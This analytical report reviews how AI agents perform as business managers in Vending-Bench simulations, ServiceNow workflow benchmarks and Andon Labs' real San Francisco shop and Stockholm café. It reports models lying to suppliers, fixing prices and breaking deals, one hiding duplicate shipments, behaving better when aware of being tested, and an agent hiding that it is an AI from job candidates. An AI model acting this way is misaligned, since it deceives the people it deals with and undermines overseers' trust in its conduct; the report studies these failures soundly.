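These scores could be much higher. Andon Labs estimates that a strong strategy could make roughly $63,000 in the year, according to the *Vending-Bench 2* page by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. GPT-6 Astra made about a quarter of that. The estimate is a calculation, not a person's score in the game, so it doesn't show whether a human manager would do better.

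### Lies to suppliers and deals with rivals

Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model could see the true figure or its reasoning shows that it invented the number on purpose. This rule is sensible because models often misremember prices. Some cases are quite clear. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a new supplier it was paying $1.00, a discount it had asked for and not received. The new supplier matched the invented price. In another run, it multiplied a list of real prices by about 0.79 and presented the results as what its last distributor had charged.

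Other misconduct involved goods and refunds. GPT-6 Sol sold stock that it had promised to withdraw. Grok 4.7 wrote a rule in its own notes to keep quiet about duplicate shipments. This raises a different concern, because a written rule turns a single dishonest choice into a regular practice.

Agents have fixed prices in Vending-Bench Arena, a second version of the test where several agents run machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 competed under human pseudonyms. All three were buying drinks at $1.50. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14 once the others had agreed, according to a TechCrunch article quoted by Reece (2026). *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) reports that Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, more than either rival.

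Opus 5 averaged $11,182 when it ran a machine alone, but that article says it won the competition with that amount, and Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) also attaches the figure to the three-way test. TechFeed reports separate results for the July competition, in which GPT-5.6 Sol finished first with about $7,400, Opus 5 second with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 third with about $3,200. Opus 5 broke the most agreements but came second, which weakens the popular account that it won by cheating.

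Later results also suggest that high scores do not depend on dishonesty. GPT-6 Astra has the best balance and no recorded lies. In September's four arena games, GPT-6 Sol averaged $10,530, Opus 5.5 $8,094 and Grok 4.7 $7,930, and none of them colluded. Opus 5.5 considered price-fixing about thirty times and rejected it each time. But the successors of well-behaved models have not always behaved as well. GPT-6 Sol is the first OpenAI model that Andon Labs has seen lie to suppliers. Earlier in the year, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported that Claude Fable 5 had returned to the deceptive bargaining that Opus 4.8 had mostly given up. In other internal simulations at Andon Labs, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

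The instructions may encourage some of this behaviour. The agent in the solo test learns that only its bank balance matters. According to *Andon Labs*, a web page on the company's part in Anthropic's safety testing, the prompt for the arena test of Claude Mythos Preview also threatened the less profitable agents with shutdown. A business owner would probably give gentler instructions, although "double revenue in six months" is also a single number with a deadline. The prompt alone does not explain the lies, since GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 also had every reason to fix prices and did not.

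Steve's policy engine only partly protects against this kind of conduct. Refusing a refund could break one of its rules, but inventing a quote in an email to a supplier involves no spending and affects no customer, so an owner would need to check separately whether the messages are true.

### GPT-4o as chief executive

Researchers have tested LLMs as managers of simulated businesses since at least 2024. From February to July of that year, researchers had 344 people play a game based on the American car industry, and then gave the same game to GPT-4o. The human players were students at universities in Central and South Asia and senior staff at a South Asian bank. Each round represented a financial year and offered more than 500,000 possible combinations of decisions. The aim was to raise the company's market value for as long as possible without being fired by a virtual board. The Lowdown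 Blog reposted the researchers' account of the experiment.

The researchers compared GPT-4o with four of the human players, the two best students and two executives. It beat them on nearly every measure, including market share and profit, but the board fired it before the students. GPT-4o had pursued rapid growth, and when the game introduced a market collapse modelled on the Covid-19 pandemic, it had too little flexibility to adjust. The students had kept inventories low and avoided rigid contracts. The executives made the same mistake as GPT-4o, and the board fired them early too.

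Four people are too few to show much about human managers, and the researchers' own start-up, Strategize.inc, made the game and sells related services. The study is most useful for showing how much the result depends on the scoring, since the AI won on profit but failed at half of its task if survival is counted. Skyfall's target has the same problem, because revenue at six months is little indication of whether a company could survive a bad seventh month.

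### What simulations leave out

In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 spent much of a simulated year in the vending business wondering whether it was taking a test. It recalled reading the benchmark's paper, including that each product has a fixed price sensitivity and base sales level. It suspected a trap when a supplier closed and took customer complaints for test questions. It placed small orders that did not qualify for wholesale prices, bargained weakly and finished twelfth, according to the Chinese news article *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (新智元, 2026). Some of its suspicions were correct, since the benchmark's public description mentions dishonest suppliers and sudden closures.

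It is uncertain whether the suspicion caused the low score, because Fable 5.1, an earlier model in the series, also did poorly, with $5,422. But a model that recognises a simulated business as a test may act differently in a real shop, for better or worse. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) found some direct evidence of this in another setting, using a task designed to tempt Fable 5.2 into cheating. The model cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt included a line saying that the task measured agents' behaviour. The author describes the work as tentative, and a line in a prompt is a cruder signal than a year of odd suppliers. Still, the result is a reason to distrust good conduct in a test that the model can identify.

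The limits designers set in advance can also make a simulation too easy, as the first Vending-Bench was before Andon Labs added bad suppliers and refund demands. They rule out opportunities too. In the park, nobody can invent a new type of attraction, and the vending agent cannot sell anything that doesn't fit in a machine. Founders of real companies often make their money from this sort of change.

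Demand is perhaps the largest omission from these simulations. Simulated customers arrive according to a formula, and the manager's task is to serve them well, whereas a new online business may attract no customers at all. In *Make Me a Million-Bench*, Andon Labs has AI agents start real businesses. The ventures at the top of its page had made between zero and four sales each, and all had lost money.

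### Why the two verdicts differ

The most important difference between the theme park and vending machine tests is whom the models were compared with. Skyfall used people who had played the same maps repeatedly, while the first Vending-Bench had a single human participant. Changing the human standard can reverse the conclusion even within one simulation. The best vending agent still reaches 25% of the $63,000 estimate, which seems much closer to Skyfall's results than to a victory over people.

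The kind of work matters too. A vending agent spends its time searching, writing emails, comparing prices and keeping records, all tasks that LLMs are heavily trained on. Skyfall's park depends on geometry, and the simple placement rules showed how much this hurt the models' performance. The harnesses also differ. An agent in Vending-Bench 2 can take many actions a day and look up its old notes, whereas the models in the park could take only one action a day and, except after practice, had only a five-day memory.

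A good park manager can keep reinvesting until the park is worth millions, which widens the lead over weaker managers. A vending machine has a limited number of slots and passers-by, so an excellent manager cannot outperform a competent one by nearly as much. The models are also from different periods, since the park scores date from 2025 and the best vending scores from September 2026.

Skyfall's software businesses partly resemble both simulations. Their daily work is mostly text and code, as with the vending machine, and doesn't require the spatial planning that the park does. But the goal of doubling revenue makes them more like the park, where a manager has to spend now for later growth and where neglect takes a while to show. Neither simulation has subscribers who pay monthly and may cancel, so neither tests the trade-off between winning new customers and keeping existing ones. Skyfall's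 result will largely depend on that trade-off.

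## Can AI predict side effects in company software?

Running a subscription business also means changing records in its software, where one change can set off others. Suppose an agent closes a customer's account to stop a monthly charge, but a previous owner set up the software to delete a customer's files when their account is closed. The agent sees only that its request succeeded, and learns that the files were deleted when the customer complains.

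Larger organisations have many more of these hidden connections. ServiceNow sells them a platform for handling IT requests, equipment, expenses and similar work. Each customer can add its own business rules, which are short scripts that run when a record changes, and workflows, which are longer processes that can involve several steps and systems. Researchers at Skyfall, including two of its founders, used a ServiceNow test system to measure how well LLMs cope with such connections, and published the results in January 2026 in *World of Workflows* (Gupta, Li and colleagues).

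### How a successful action can break a rule

The paper's main example involves two workflows. The first lowers a user's security clearance by one level if a new assignment leaves them with more than three pieces of equipment. The second runs whenever a user's clearance changes and takes away any equipment that requires a higher clearance than the user now has.

In an invented example, a user has clearance level 3 and already holds items A, B and C. Items A and B require level 1, and C requires level 3. An agent has to assign two more items, D and E, which both require level 3.

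1. The agent assigns D, and the tool reports success. The user now has four items, so the first workflow lowers the clearance to level 2.
2. The drop in clearance starts the second workflow, which takes away C and D.
3. The agent assigns E, and the tool again reports success. The user now has three items, so neither workflow runs.

The information available to the agent indicates that a level 3 user now holds five items, but the database shows a level 2 user holding items A, B and E. This user's having E breaks the company's rule against giving people equipment above their clearance. Both assignments looked correct when the agent made them.

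### Scores with and without database logs

The test system had more than 4,000 business rules and 55 active workflows. Gupta and colleagues wrote 234 tasks for it, in four categories:

- 50 jobs of about 13 steps each, which an agent had to complete without breaking a stated rule;
- 50 records of past actions, in which the model had to find the broken rule and the action responsible;
- 67 tasks of predicting which database changes would follow from given actions;
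- 67 tasks of working backwards from the changes to the actions.

In the first two categories, the researchers compared two kinds of feedback. Ordinary tool responses contained a success message, an error or the requested record. The fuller version added a log of database changes, with the old and new value of each field, including changes made by hidden workflows. The log did not include the workflows themselves. These are the results for the 50 jobs:

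| Model | Completed, ordinary responses | Completed with no rule broken, ordinary responses | Completed, with logs | Completed with no rule broken, with logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32% | 4% | 58% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38% | 6% | 42% | 16% |
| GPT-5.1 | 22% | 2% | 32% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26% | 8% | 36% | 14% |

According to the paper, logs raised the task success rate up to sevenfold. That figure counts only jobs the agent completed without breaking a rule, and it starts from a very low base. GPT-5.1 went from one such job in 50 to seven. When jobs completed with broken rules are also counted, the largest improvement was 1.8 times.

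The 50 jobs are variations on ten templates, all based on sequences of actions that experts had designed to break a rule. The agents were also told to follow the listed steps in order. The scores therefore show how agents handle traps, but give little idea of how often they would meet one in ordinary work. Some failures are still worrying. When a job was impossible without breaking a rule, no model correctly reported this, although they had all been instructed to.

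### Missing information and weak reasoning

Missing information accounts for a large part of the failures. When GPT-5.1 had to find the broken rule in a record of past actions, logs raised its accuracy from 4% to 42%. Models with logs were very accurate at finding a single violation but had trouble with combined violations, where the record was about twice as long.

Weak reasoning explains many of the failures that remain when the models have logs. Even with logs, the best model completed only 30% of the jobs cleanly. Across the four models, logs raised the number of clean jobs from 10 to 37 out of 200, but the number completed with a broken rule fell only from 49 to 47. The models often lost track of users and equipment as changes accumulated, and sometimes treated a job as finished after a workflow had reversed it.

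A log is also available only after the action. In the equipment example, the agent could have learned from the log not to assign E, but by then C was already gone. To avoid losing C, the agent would have needed to predict what assigning D would do.

The researchers scored such predictions by their overlap with the real changes:

overlap = correct predictions / (correct predictions + missed changes + wrong predictions)

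If an action causes ten changes and a model predicts eight, six of them correctly, the overlap is 6 / (6 correct + 4 missed + 2 wrong), or 50%. On average, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 22%, and GPT-5.1 scored 18%. The models had the structure of the database tables and some examples, but not the rules. Nobody could work out from general knowledge that a fourth piece of equipment lowers a user's clearance, so the low scores partly reflect missing information.

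When asked to infer an action from the changes it caused, the models named the right tool about 80% of the time but got the whole action right at most 28% of the time. One of the more mundane errors, which was common, was giving a username where the database needed an internal ID. A good harness could catch this.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that agents need a world model of the system they work in, but their experiment did not test one. Like the test with a perfect world model in the theme-park game, it shows that accurate information is valuable, but not how an agent could get it in practice.

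### Later models

The agents in Skyfall's test ran on models from 2025. *GlobeBench* (Saban, Bannur and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models, most of them newer, on predicting how software, games and other systems would respond to an action. On average, the models succeeded in 43.5% of tasks where the action changed nothing, but in only 5.1% of tasks where it also changed things it did not name. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 34.3% of the tasks with these side effects.

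These figures probably make the models look worse at foreseeing side effects than they are. Almost all of the hardest tasks also involve very long histories, one wrong value fails the whole answer, and refusals by four Claude models count as failures. The researchers work for Patronus AI, which sells a world model that came 19th of the 20. Another specialised world model came 15th, so training a model to simulate software does not guarantee that it will outperform a strong general LLM at that task.

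Agents have also improved at completing work in company software, though even the best one still fails about half of the tasks in one demanding test. EnterpriseOps-Gym, a benchmark by ServiceNow's researchers, checks the final state of the database for unfinished work, policy breaches and unintended side effects. Claude Fable 5 has the best score, 51.1%, on Artificial Analysis' *EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA Benchmark*, a live leaderboard that includes GPT-6.2 models. According to Artificial Analysis' *EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA* (2026), that model passed 79% of the individual checks in July, but a task counts only if every check passes. Scores were lowest in human resources (26%) and IT service management (28%), where work follows the strictest policies.

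### Learning the rules in advance or looking them up

In May 2026, researchers at ServiceNow and Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, questioned whether an agent that can read a company's rules needs to learn them (Sethumadhavan Nair, Bechard and colleagues, 2026, *Do Enterprise Systems Need Learned World Models?*). ServiceNow stores its business rules as records, so an agent with permission can look them up.

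To test learning in advance, the researchers set up 64 artificial companies in six industries on the ServiceNow platform and recorded 27,243 examples of an action and its effects. They used examples from some of the companies to fine-tune three open LLMs, which means training them further on this one task. As an alternative, they built a "discovery agent", an LLM with a single tool for querying the live system. It could query rules, records and settings up to 15 times before predicting what an action would do.

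The main test, CascadeBench, uses invented businesses whose tables appear in no real product, so a model cannot rely on having seen them. In each example, one action triggers three to seven rules. The score is again the overlap between predicted and actual changes.

Fine-tuning worked very well on companies similar to those in the training data, where Gemma-4-31B scored 91.6% and Qwen-3.6-27B scored 82.0%. On CascadeBench, both fell to about 41%, even though the prompt included the relevant rules. That was only 3.3 and 1.5 percentage points better, respectively, than the same models without fine-tuning. Qwen-3.5-27B kept a more useful advantage, scoring 50.9% with fine-tuning and 40.4% without it.

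The next comparison shows how much it helped to look up the rules on CascadeBench:

| Model | No rules | Looks up rules | Receives all relevant rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 9.8% | 32.1% | 41.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.9% | 32.0% | 40.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.4% | 31.2% | 41.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.3% | 29.7% | 38.2% |
| Qwen-3.6-27B, fine-tuned | 9.7% | 28.8% | 40.5% |
| Qwen-3.5-27B, fine-tuned | 10.6% | 21.5% | 50.9% |
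| Gemma-4-31B, fine-tuned | 12.2% | 12.5% | 41.3% |

For the first four models, looking up the rules gave about 70% of the benefit of being given all of them. Gemma gained almost nothing, which the researchers attribute to weaker models using tools unreliably. Looking up the rules also helped on Skyfall's own prediction tasks, but by less. Opus 4.6's score rose from 39.5% to 44.8% when predicting the effects of one action, and from 10.5% to 19.9% for a sequence of five.

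These results support looking up the rules in an unfamiliar system, but the test was unusually hard on the fine-tuned models because moving to a business with entirely new tables is a much larger change than most companies make when they revise a policy. The researchers also give no score for the discovery agent on the familiar companies, so any drop in its performance is unknown. The full version of *Do Enterprise Systems Need Learned World Models?* recommends combining learned knowledge with looking things up. The conference abstract goes further and advises designers to have agents discover the rules "rather than rely on fixed world models".

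Giving a model every rule didn't solve the problem either. In one example, marking a supplier's invoice as fully matched set off six rules and 44 changes. A model with all six rules in its prompt made 22 predictions, 15 of them correct. It followed the first two rules well but missed most of the later effects, including the creation of a payment record. An AI manager with the same weakness could update an invoice without predicting that this would also start a payment.

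### Keeping a record of the rules

An agent can also work out a company's rules after it is deployed and write them down. In *Continual Enterprise World Model Discovery in Dynamic Systems* (2026), a follow-up led by ServiceNow's research group, Mishra, Vazquez and colleagues gave an agent a system with 25 hidden rules. The agent changed records, watched what else changed and listed the rules it inferred. It could also read the rule definitions while building the list. An LLM then used the finished list to predict the effects of new actions without querying the system again.

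Averaged over three LLMs, this method scored 81.8%, compared with 74.0% for an agent that looked up the rules for every question. Most of the advantage came from predicting fewer changes that never happened. Building the list took extra work, but the method saved at least that much work after 45 to 86 questions. The list is effectively a world model, although it consists of readable rules and leaves the LLM's weights unchanged. ServiceNow's later result is therefore closer to Skyfall's position than ServiceNow's May paper was.

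The researchers then altered the system three times without announcing it. All three LLMs detected a changed rule and a new one, but none dropped a rule that the researchers had switched off. Each had tested the old rule, found no effect, and still kept it on the list. After that change, agents that rebuilt their lists from scratch scored between 3 and 10 points higher. The procedure had no step in which the LLM checked whether an expected effect had failed to appear. Steve's comparison of forecasts with outcomes could in principle catch this kind of error.

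Another result is less encouraging for Steve's code world model. When the researchers ran the list as a program instead of giving it to an LLM, the average score fell to 60.6%. Their format allowed each rule only one trigger and one effect, and the program, unlike the LLM, could not follow a change from one rule into the next. A more capable program might avoid this, so the result is better evidence about that format than about code in general.

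### Taking over an unfamiliar business

In both Skyfall's and ServiceNow's tests, LLMs predicted side effects badly from general knowledge, improved with better information and still lost track of long chains of effects. The results are not fully independent, because CascadeBench borrows its scoring method from World of Workflows. The companies differ mainly on the remedy, and each prefers one that suits its business. Skyfall is building what its investor NextView calls an "Enterprise World Model", so it benefits if customers believe that ordinary LLM agents are not enough. ServiceNow sells the platform that holds the rules, so it benefits if agents have to consult it. ServiceNow also calls unaided models' scores on its own benchmark a floor and says they do not reflect what its products can deliver.

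The evidence favours having an AI agent that takes over a small software company read how the software works before changing anything. A buyer normally gets the program's code, payment settings and automatic emails, and the agent could read all of these. It could then keep a written list of what it finds, as long as something regularly checks the list for rules that no longer apply.

Learning by experiment is riskier in a real company than in a benchmark, where researchers can restore the records afterwards. If an agent marks an invoice as paid to see what happens, the software may send the customer a receipt. The agent should therefore experiment on a copy of the system where it can.

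Some of the most important side effects, such as customers cancelling after a price rise, have no written rule that an AI could look up. Skyfall's argument for a learned world model is strongest for these effects, but World of Workflows and CascadeBench both measure changes in a database, so neither shows whether an AI can predict them.

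## Shops and a café managed by AI

Owners of real shops worry every day that customers will quietly stop coming, which no database rule predicts. Andon Labs, the start-up behind Vending-Bench, has run the longest trials of AI managers with real customers. Since 2025, it has put LLM agents in charge of office vending machines, a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm, while people do the physical work.

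| Business | Start | LLM | Starting money | Latest reported position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's office shop | Spring 2025 | Claude Sonnet 3.7, later 4.0 and 4.5 | – | Few loss-making weeks by December 2025 |
| Andon Market, San Francisco | April 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $100,000 | About $62,000 left in September 2026 |
| Andon Café, Stockholm | April 2026 | Gemini, later GPT-5.5 | 300,000 kronor (about $28,000) | Still no profit in November 2026 |

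### The first month of Project Vend

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a fridge with some baskets on top and an iPad for payment. As *Project Vend* explains, the agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers on the messaging service Slack. It kept notes because the shop's full history was too long for the model to read at once. Its instructions were to make a profit and avoid bankruptcy, defined as a balance below zero.

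Andon Labs' staff restocked the fridge for an hourly fee. They also acted as the wholesaler without telling Claudius, whose email tool could not reach anyone outside the experiment. This first phase therefore shows little about how an agent deals with independent suppliers.

Claudius did some of the work well. It quickly found two sellers of a Dutch chocolate milk that an employee wanted, and it began taking pre-orders after a customer suggested the idea. But the shop lost money. One customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, which cost $15 online, and Claudius only replied that it would keep the request in mind. It quoted prices for tungsten cubes without checking what they cost. The shop's value fell most sharply because Claudius bought a large number of metal cubes and then priced them below cost. For a time it told customers to send payments to an account it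 had made up.

Claudius also gave discounts to almost anyone who asked. An employee pointed out that a 25% discount for Anthropic staff made little sense when 99% of the customers were Anthropic staff. Claudius agreed and announced a plan to end discount codes, but was offering them again within days. Steve is supposed to learn by storing lessons outside the LLM. Claudius had tools for that too, so storing a lesson doesn't guarantee that an agent will apply it.

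The oddest failure began on 31 March 2025, when Claudius described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. It then claimed to have signed a contract in person at the home address of the Simpsons, the cartoon family. The next morning it promised to wear a blue blazer and a red tie while delivering goods, and when employees objected, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. It returned to normal after recording in its notes an imaginary meeting in which security had explained the episode as an April Fool's joke. Anthropic could not work out what had caused the failure, which a test lasting an hour or two would probably have missed.

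Many of the Anthropic employees who were Claudius's customers tried to make it misbehave for fun. An ordinary shop would face less of this. But Claudius never had to find customers, because its fridge was in a building full of potential ones.

### Better tools and stricter procedures

Anthropic and Andon Labs kept the shop going but replaced the LLM with Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. They added a customer database, a web browser, reminders and a stock list that always showed what each item had cost. Claudius could now collect payment before ordering, but it still could not pay for purchases itself, so a person checked each one.

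Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) reports that none of the company's agents had made a meaningful profit, even though its staff regularly intervened. One agent was adding "trust" and "business" scores to its messages at a customer's request, and seemed to prioritize those scores over profit. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that by December the shop had grown to include machines in New York and London, and weeks with a negative profit margin had largely disappeared.

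Anthropic credits much of the improvement to procedures. When a customer asked for a new product, Claudius now had to research the price and delivery time before answering. Its prices rose and its delivery estimates grew longer, but both became more realistic. This supports Skyfall's view that a better harness can make a large difference. The size of that difference is hard to judge, because the LLM improved over the same months and the customers grew tired of asking for discounts.

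Adding a manager helped much less. Anthropic gave Claudius a chief executive, a second agent named Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and whose approval was required for financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half. But Cash tripled refunds and doubled store credits, which cost the shop at least as much. It refused over 100 of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently but granted about eight times as many. In one message it reported revenue of $2,649.20 against a quarterly target of $15,000 and miscalculated the remaining gap by about $64. On some nights the two agents exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning.

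Anthropic's explanation is that Cash and Claudius ran on the same LLM and so shared its blind spots. A third agent, Clothius, designed and sold T-shirts and other branded goods, and did better, partly because its job was clearly separate. Steve also divides work among specialist agents under an orchestrator. Project Vend suggests that Steve's specialists may be useful, but that an agent is a poor check on another running on the same model. Fixed limits in ordinary software, such as Claudius's lack of a payment tool, are harder to get around by persuasion.

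The agents remained gullible. Claudius and Cash were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such deals. After a report of shoplifting, Claudius offered an employee a security job, though it had no authority to hire and the pay of $10 an hour was well below California's minimum wage. Anthropic also let Wall Street Journal reporters test the system in their newsroom. They talked the agent into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

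Anthropic concluded that the agents still needed a lot of human help, both with deliveries and with resolving problems with customers. It also acknowledged that the business could not yet reliably make a profit on even its most popular items. By the following April, Andon Labs was more optimistic. In a post quoted in Feedbagel's *Andon Labs Gives AI Control of San Francisco Retail Store*, it called running vending machines "too easy" for the best models.

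### Andon Market and its manager, Luna

For its harder test, Andon Labs signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district. The rent is $7,500 a month, according to The Hustle's *What happens when your AI boss is kinda dumb?*. An agent called Luna received $100,000, a company card and internet access, with instructions to open a shop and make a profit. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna designed the brand, chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, commissioned a mural and hired the staff. Schäfer's *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco*, which draws on reporting by Der Spiegel, adds that Luna can use the bank account and accounting software and has other agents working under it.

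The shop opened in April 2026, and Luna failed to schedule anyone to work on the first day (SFist, 2026). The New York Times, as quoted by RetailOwner, found empty front windows, no signs, two boxes of an imitation Connect Four game, four copies of a book about mushrooms and many candles. Luna had planned to do without price tags so that customers would have to phone it for prices, but the staff tagged the goods anyway. Luna still set the prices, and it charged $48 for a history of the atomic bomb that still had its original $25 label.

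In September a reporter from SFGATE visited on a sunny weekday afternoon and found no other customers. He tried to buy an Olipop root beer, but the clerk was not allowed to sell it. He had to order it from Luna by phone, and Luna first told him the shop did not sell lollipops.

Some things had improved by then. Local artists and traders were selling tea, ceramics and children's books in the shop, on terms they had negotiated with Luna, and there were craft evenings. But Luna had still not obtained permits for the awning and sign. Felix Carson, who works there, told Der Spiegel that a human manager would have done that long ago.

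It is hard to tell how much of the managing Luna does. In Andon Market's early post *On Running a Real Business*, Luna wrote that it made dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input, and asked "the Board" for help when it got stuck. Carson told IEEE Spectrum, in an interview that Slashdot quotes, that he feels almost as if he runs the shop himself, alongside an AI with a checklist. Both accounts could be accurate, since most of Luna's decisions concern orders, schedules and messages, while Carson deals with the people who come into the shop.

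### Hiring, watching and dismissing staff

Luna advertised the jobs, interviewed candidates by phone and chose whom to hire. According to daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*, it did not tell some candidates that it was an AI, because it judged that knowing would make them less likely to take the job. Agents in Andon Labs' simulations have similarly misled suppliers to get better prices.

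*That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) links to an earlier report that Luna was paying female employees less. The shop began with only two full-time workers (Fortune, 2026), and a pay gap among so few people is weak evidence of a general bias.

Luna watches the shop through security cameras. In photos of the floor, it has repeatedly mistaken a built-in electrical cover for a loose coaster, and each time it has asked Carson to remove it. He sometimes ignores Luna's instructions to check things in the back because he doesn't want to leave the sales floor unattended. He still calls Luna a "decent manager" and praises its flexibility about time off.

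Luna was a lenient employer despite the cameras. One worker was late for 17 of 23 shifts, sometimes leaving the shop closed for hours. They also used the company card to buy snacks after Luna had withdrawn permission, and Luna once told them to "STOP" when they were about to leave the shop unattended. For months Luna gave warnings and arranged extra training but took no further action. It had written an attendance policy in the spring but then lost track of it.

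In August, Andon Labs asked Luna to search its memory for the policy and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna recommended dismissal, and people at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out, so headlines about an AI firing a human were misleading. Barmann thinks the humans led Luna to its decision, which seems fair, since they had directed it to the policy and raised the question of fit. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, said a human boss would probably have acted much sooner. Luna then moved too quickly to replace the worker, recommending a candidate who had missed their first interview and may not have been qualified.

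Only a long trial can produce this sort of evidence, because a forgotten rule does no harm on the day an agent forgets it. In this case, the problem became clear only after months of lateness. Steve's design includes written rules and a record of which one applied to each decision, which should make such a lapse easier to prevent. But a policy engine checks only the actions an agent proposes, so it would not catch a failure to act like Luna's.

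### What Andon Market has cost

Schäfer reports that by mid-September, Luna had about $62,000 left. The shop had sold 800 items for about $25,000. Over about four months, that comes to $6,250 a month, which would not cover the rent. Luna's use of Claude had cost about $26,000, more than the shop's revenue.

Andon Labs is almost certainly paying some of the shop's costs separately, which would make the true loss larger than the $38,000 fall in the published balance. If the shop started with $100,000, took in $25,000 and had $62,000 left, it spent $63,000. Four months' rent ($30,000) and the AI bill account for $56,000 of that, leaving only $7,000 for wages, stock, furniture and the mural.

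The figure most relevant to Skyfall is the cost of running Luna, about $6,500 a month. That is far more than either GPT-6 model cost for a whole simulated year in Vending-Bench, probably in part because Luna's instructions tell it to work around the clock. It would be nearly a third of the revenue of a software company with 200 customers paying $100 a month. Such a company has no cameras for an AI to watch and might need far less from it, but anyone who claims that an AI has raised a small company's revenue should also report what the AI cost to run.

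The loss is weaker evidence about Luna's ability than the missing permits and the unscheduled opening day, which are bad management regardless of how other shops perform. Petersson and his co-founder, Axel Backlund, said at the start that they did not expect the shop to be lucrative. Many new gift shops with a rent of $7,500 a month would struggle under a human manager, and there is no human-run shop with the same rent to compare Luna's with.

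### The café in Stockholm

Andon Labs opened its café on 18 April 2026 in a residential part of Stockholm. Its manager, an agent called Mona, found the suppliers, set the menu prices, hired the staff, kept the accounts and applied for the food permits, according to Business Today (2026). Mona was more open with job candidates than Luna, stating in the first line of the job advertisement that an AI was doing the hiring. About 30 people applied, some of them with doctorates, and Mona chose to interview Kajetan Grzelczak, who had four years' experience making coffee.

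Mona ordered poorly from the beginning. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) reports that in the first week it bought 120 eggs for a café with no stove. It suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven, and the staff had to explain that the eggs would probably explode. When fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, it ordered 22.5 kg of canned ones for the sandwiches. The baristas put the strangest purchases on a shelf where customers could see them and called it the "Hall of Shame".

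Andon Labs later switched Mona from Gemini to GPT-5.5, apparently to compare how the two would run the café. In Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026), Grzelczak, who works under Mona, says it was relaxed and slow to reply with Gemini. With GPT-5.5, it checked the stock down to the box and asked why a table had not ordered cinnamon buns. The ordering problem continued, however. When the reporter visited in June, there were no cinnamon buns because Mona had not ordered any, and most of the menu was unavailable.

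Other mistakes came from a poor grasp of the physical place. Mona arranged a delivery for 5 a.m. on a Sunday, when nobody was there and the driver had no key or door code. It also accepted a booking for 150 people without telling the staff. It did take advice on small matters. When Grzelczak pointed out that sandwiches made in advance went bad before anyone bought them, Mona agreed to stop the practice.

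### Where the 281,514 kronor went

A screen in the café showed that Mona had started with 300,000 kronor on 15 March and had 18,486 left in June, a loss of 281,514 kronor (93.8%) in under three months. Trading accounts for only part of that loss, because the café was open for little more than half of that time and much of the money went on setting it up.

Neither the screen nor the press reports separate the two, but earlier figures allow a rough estimate. In early May, after about two weeks of trading, the café had sold about $5,700 worth of food and drink and had less than $5,000 left, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026). At the exchange rate Nextgov/FCW used, $5,000 is about 53,600 kronor. The balance had therefore already fallen by at least 246,000 kronor, nearly nine-tenths of the total loss by the June visit, and fell by at most about 35,000 more before then. On the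 day of the visit, it fell by 715 kronor before lunch. A similar loss every day would come to about 21,000 kronor a month, which is consistent with the estimate.

This is less certain because the May report gives the original budget as a little over $21,000, or about 225,000 kronor, rather than 300,000. If Andon Labs added the other 75,000 kronor after the report, the café could have lost as much as 110,000 kronor between early May and June. Set-up costs and the first two weeks of trading would then account for about three-fifths of the total loss instead of nine-tenths. Either way, most of the money had gone before the café had been open for a month.

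This also explains how the café could be busy and nearly out of money. Qahwa World's *Two Weeks Into the AI-Run Cafe Experiment* (2026) reported 50 to 80 customers a day, which fits sales of about $400 a day if each spent $5 to $8. That is decent business for a new neighbourhood café, but two weeks of it could not replace what Mona had spent before opening.

*Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that by November the café was making fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many days running Mona cost as much as the café took in, or more. One sale can serve several people, so the November sales are not quite comparable with the spring customer count. Even so, the drop is large enough to suggest that many of the spring customers came once, out of curiosity. Others may have stopped coming because bad ordering left most of the menu unavailable.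 The LLM was also changed partway through, which makes the causes even harder to separate.

The café had 18,486 kronor in June and has made no profit since, so it has almost certainly needed more money from Andon Labs to stay open. A human owner might have closed it or changed the menu by the summer.

### Andon Labs' aims and its protections for workers

Andon Labs presents the shop and the café as a way to find and document failures before AI managers are common, rather than as a model for others to copy. In Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), its founders say they do not want a chain of AI-run shops but believe "this future is coming regardless".

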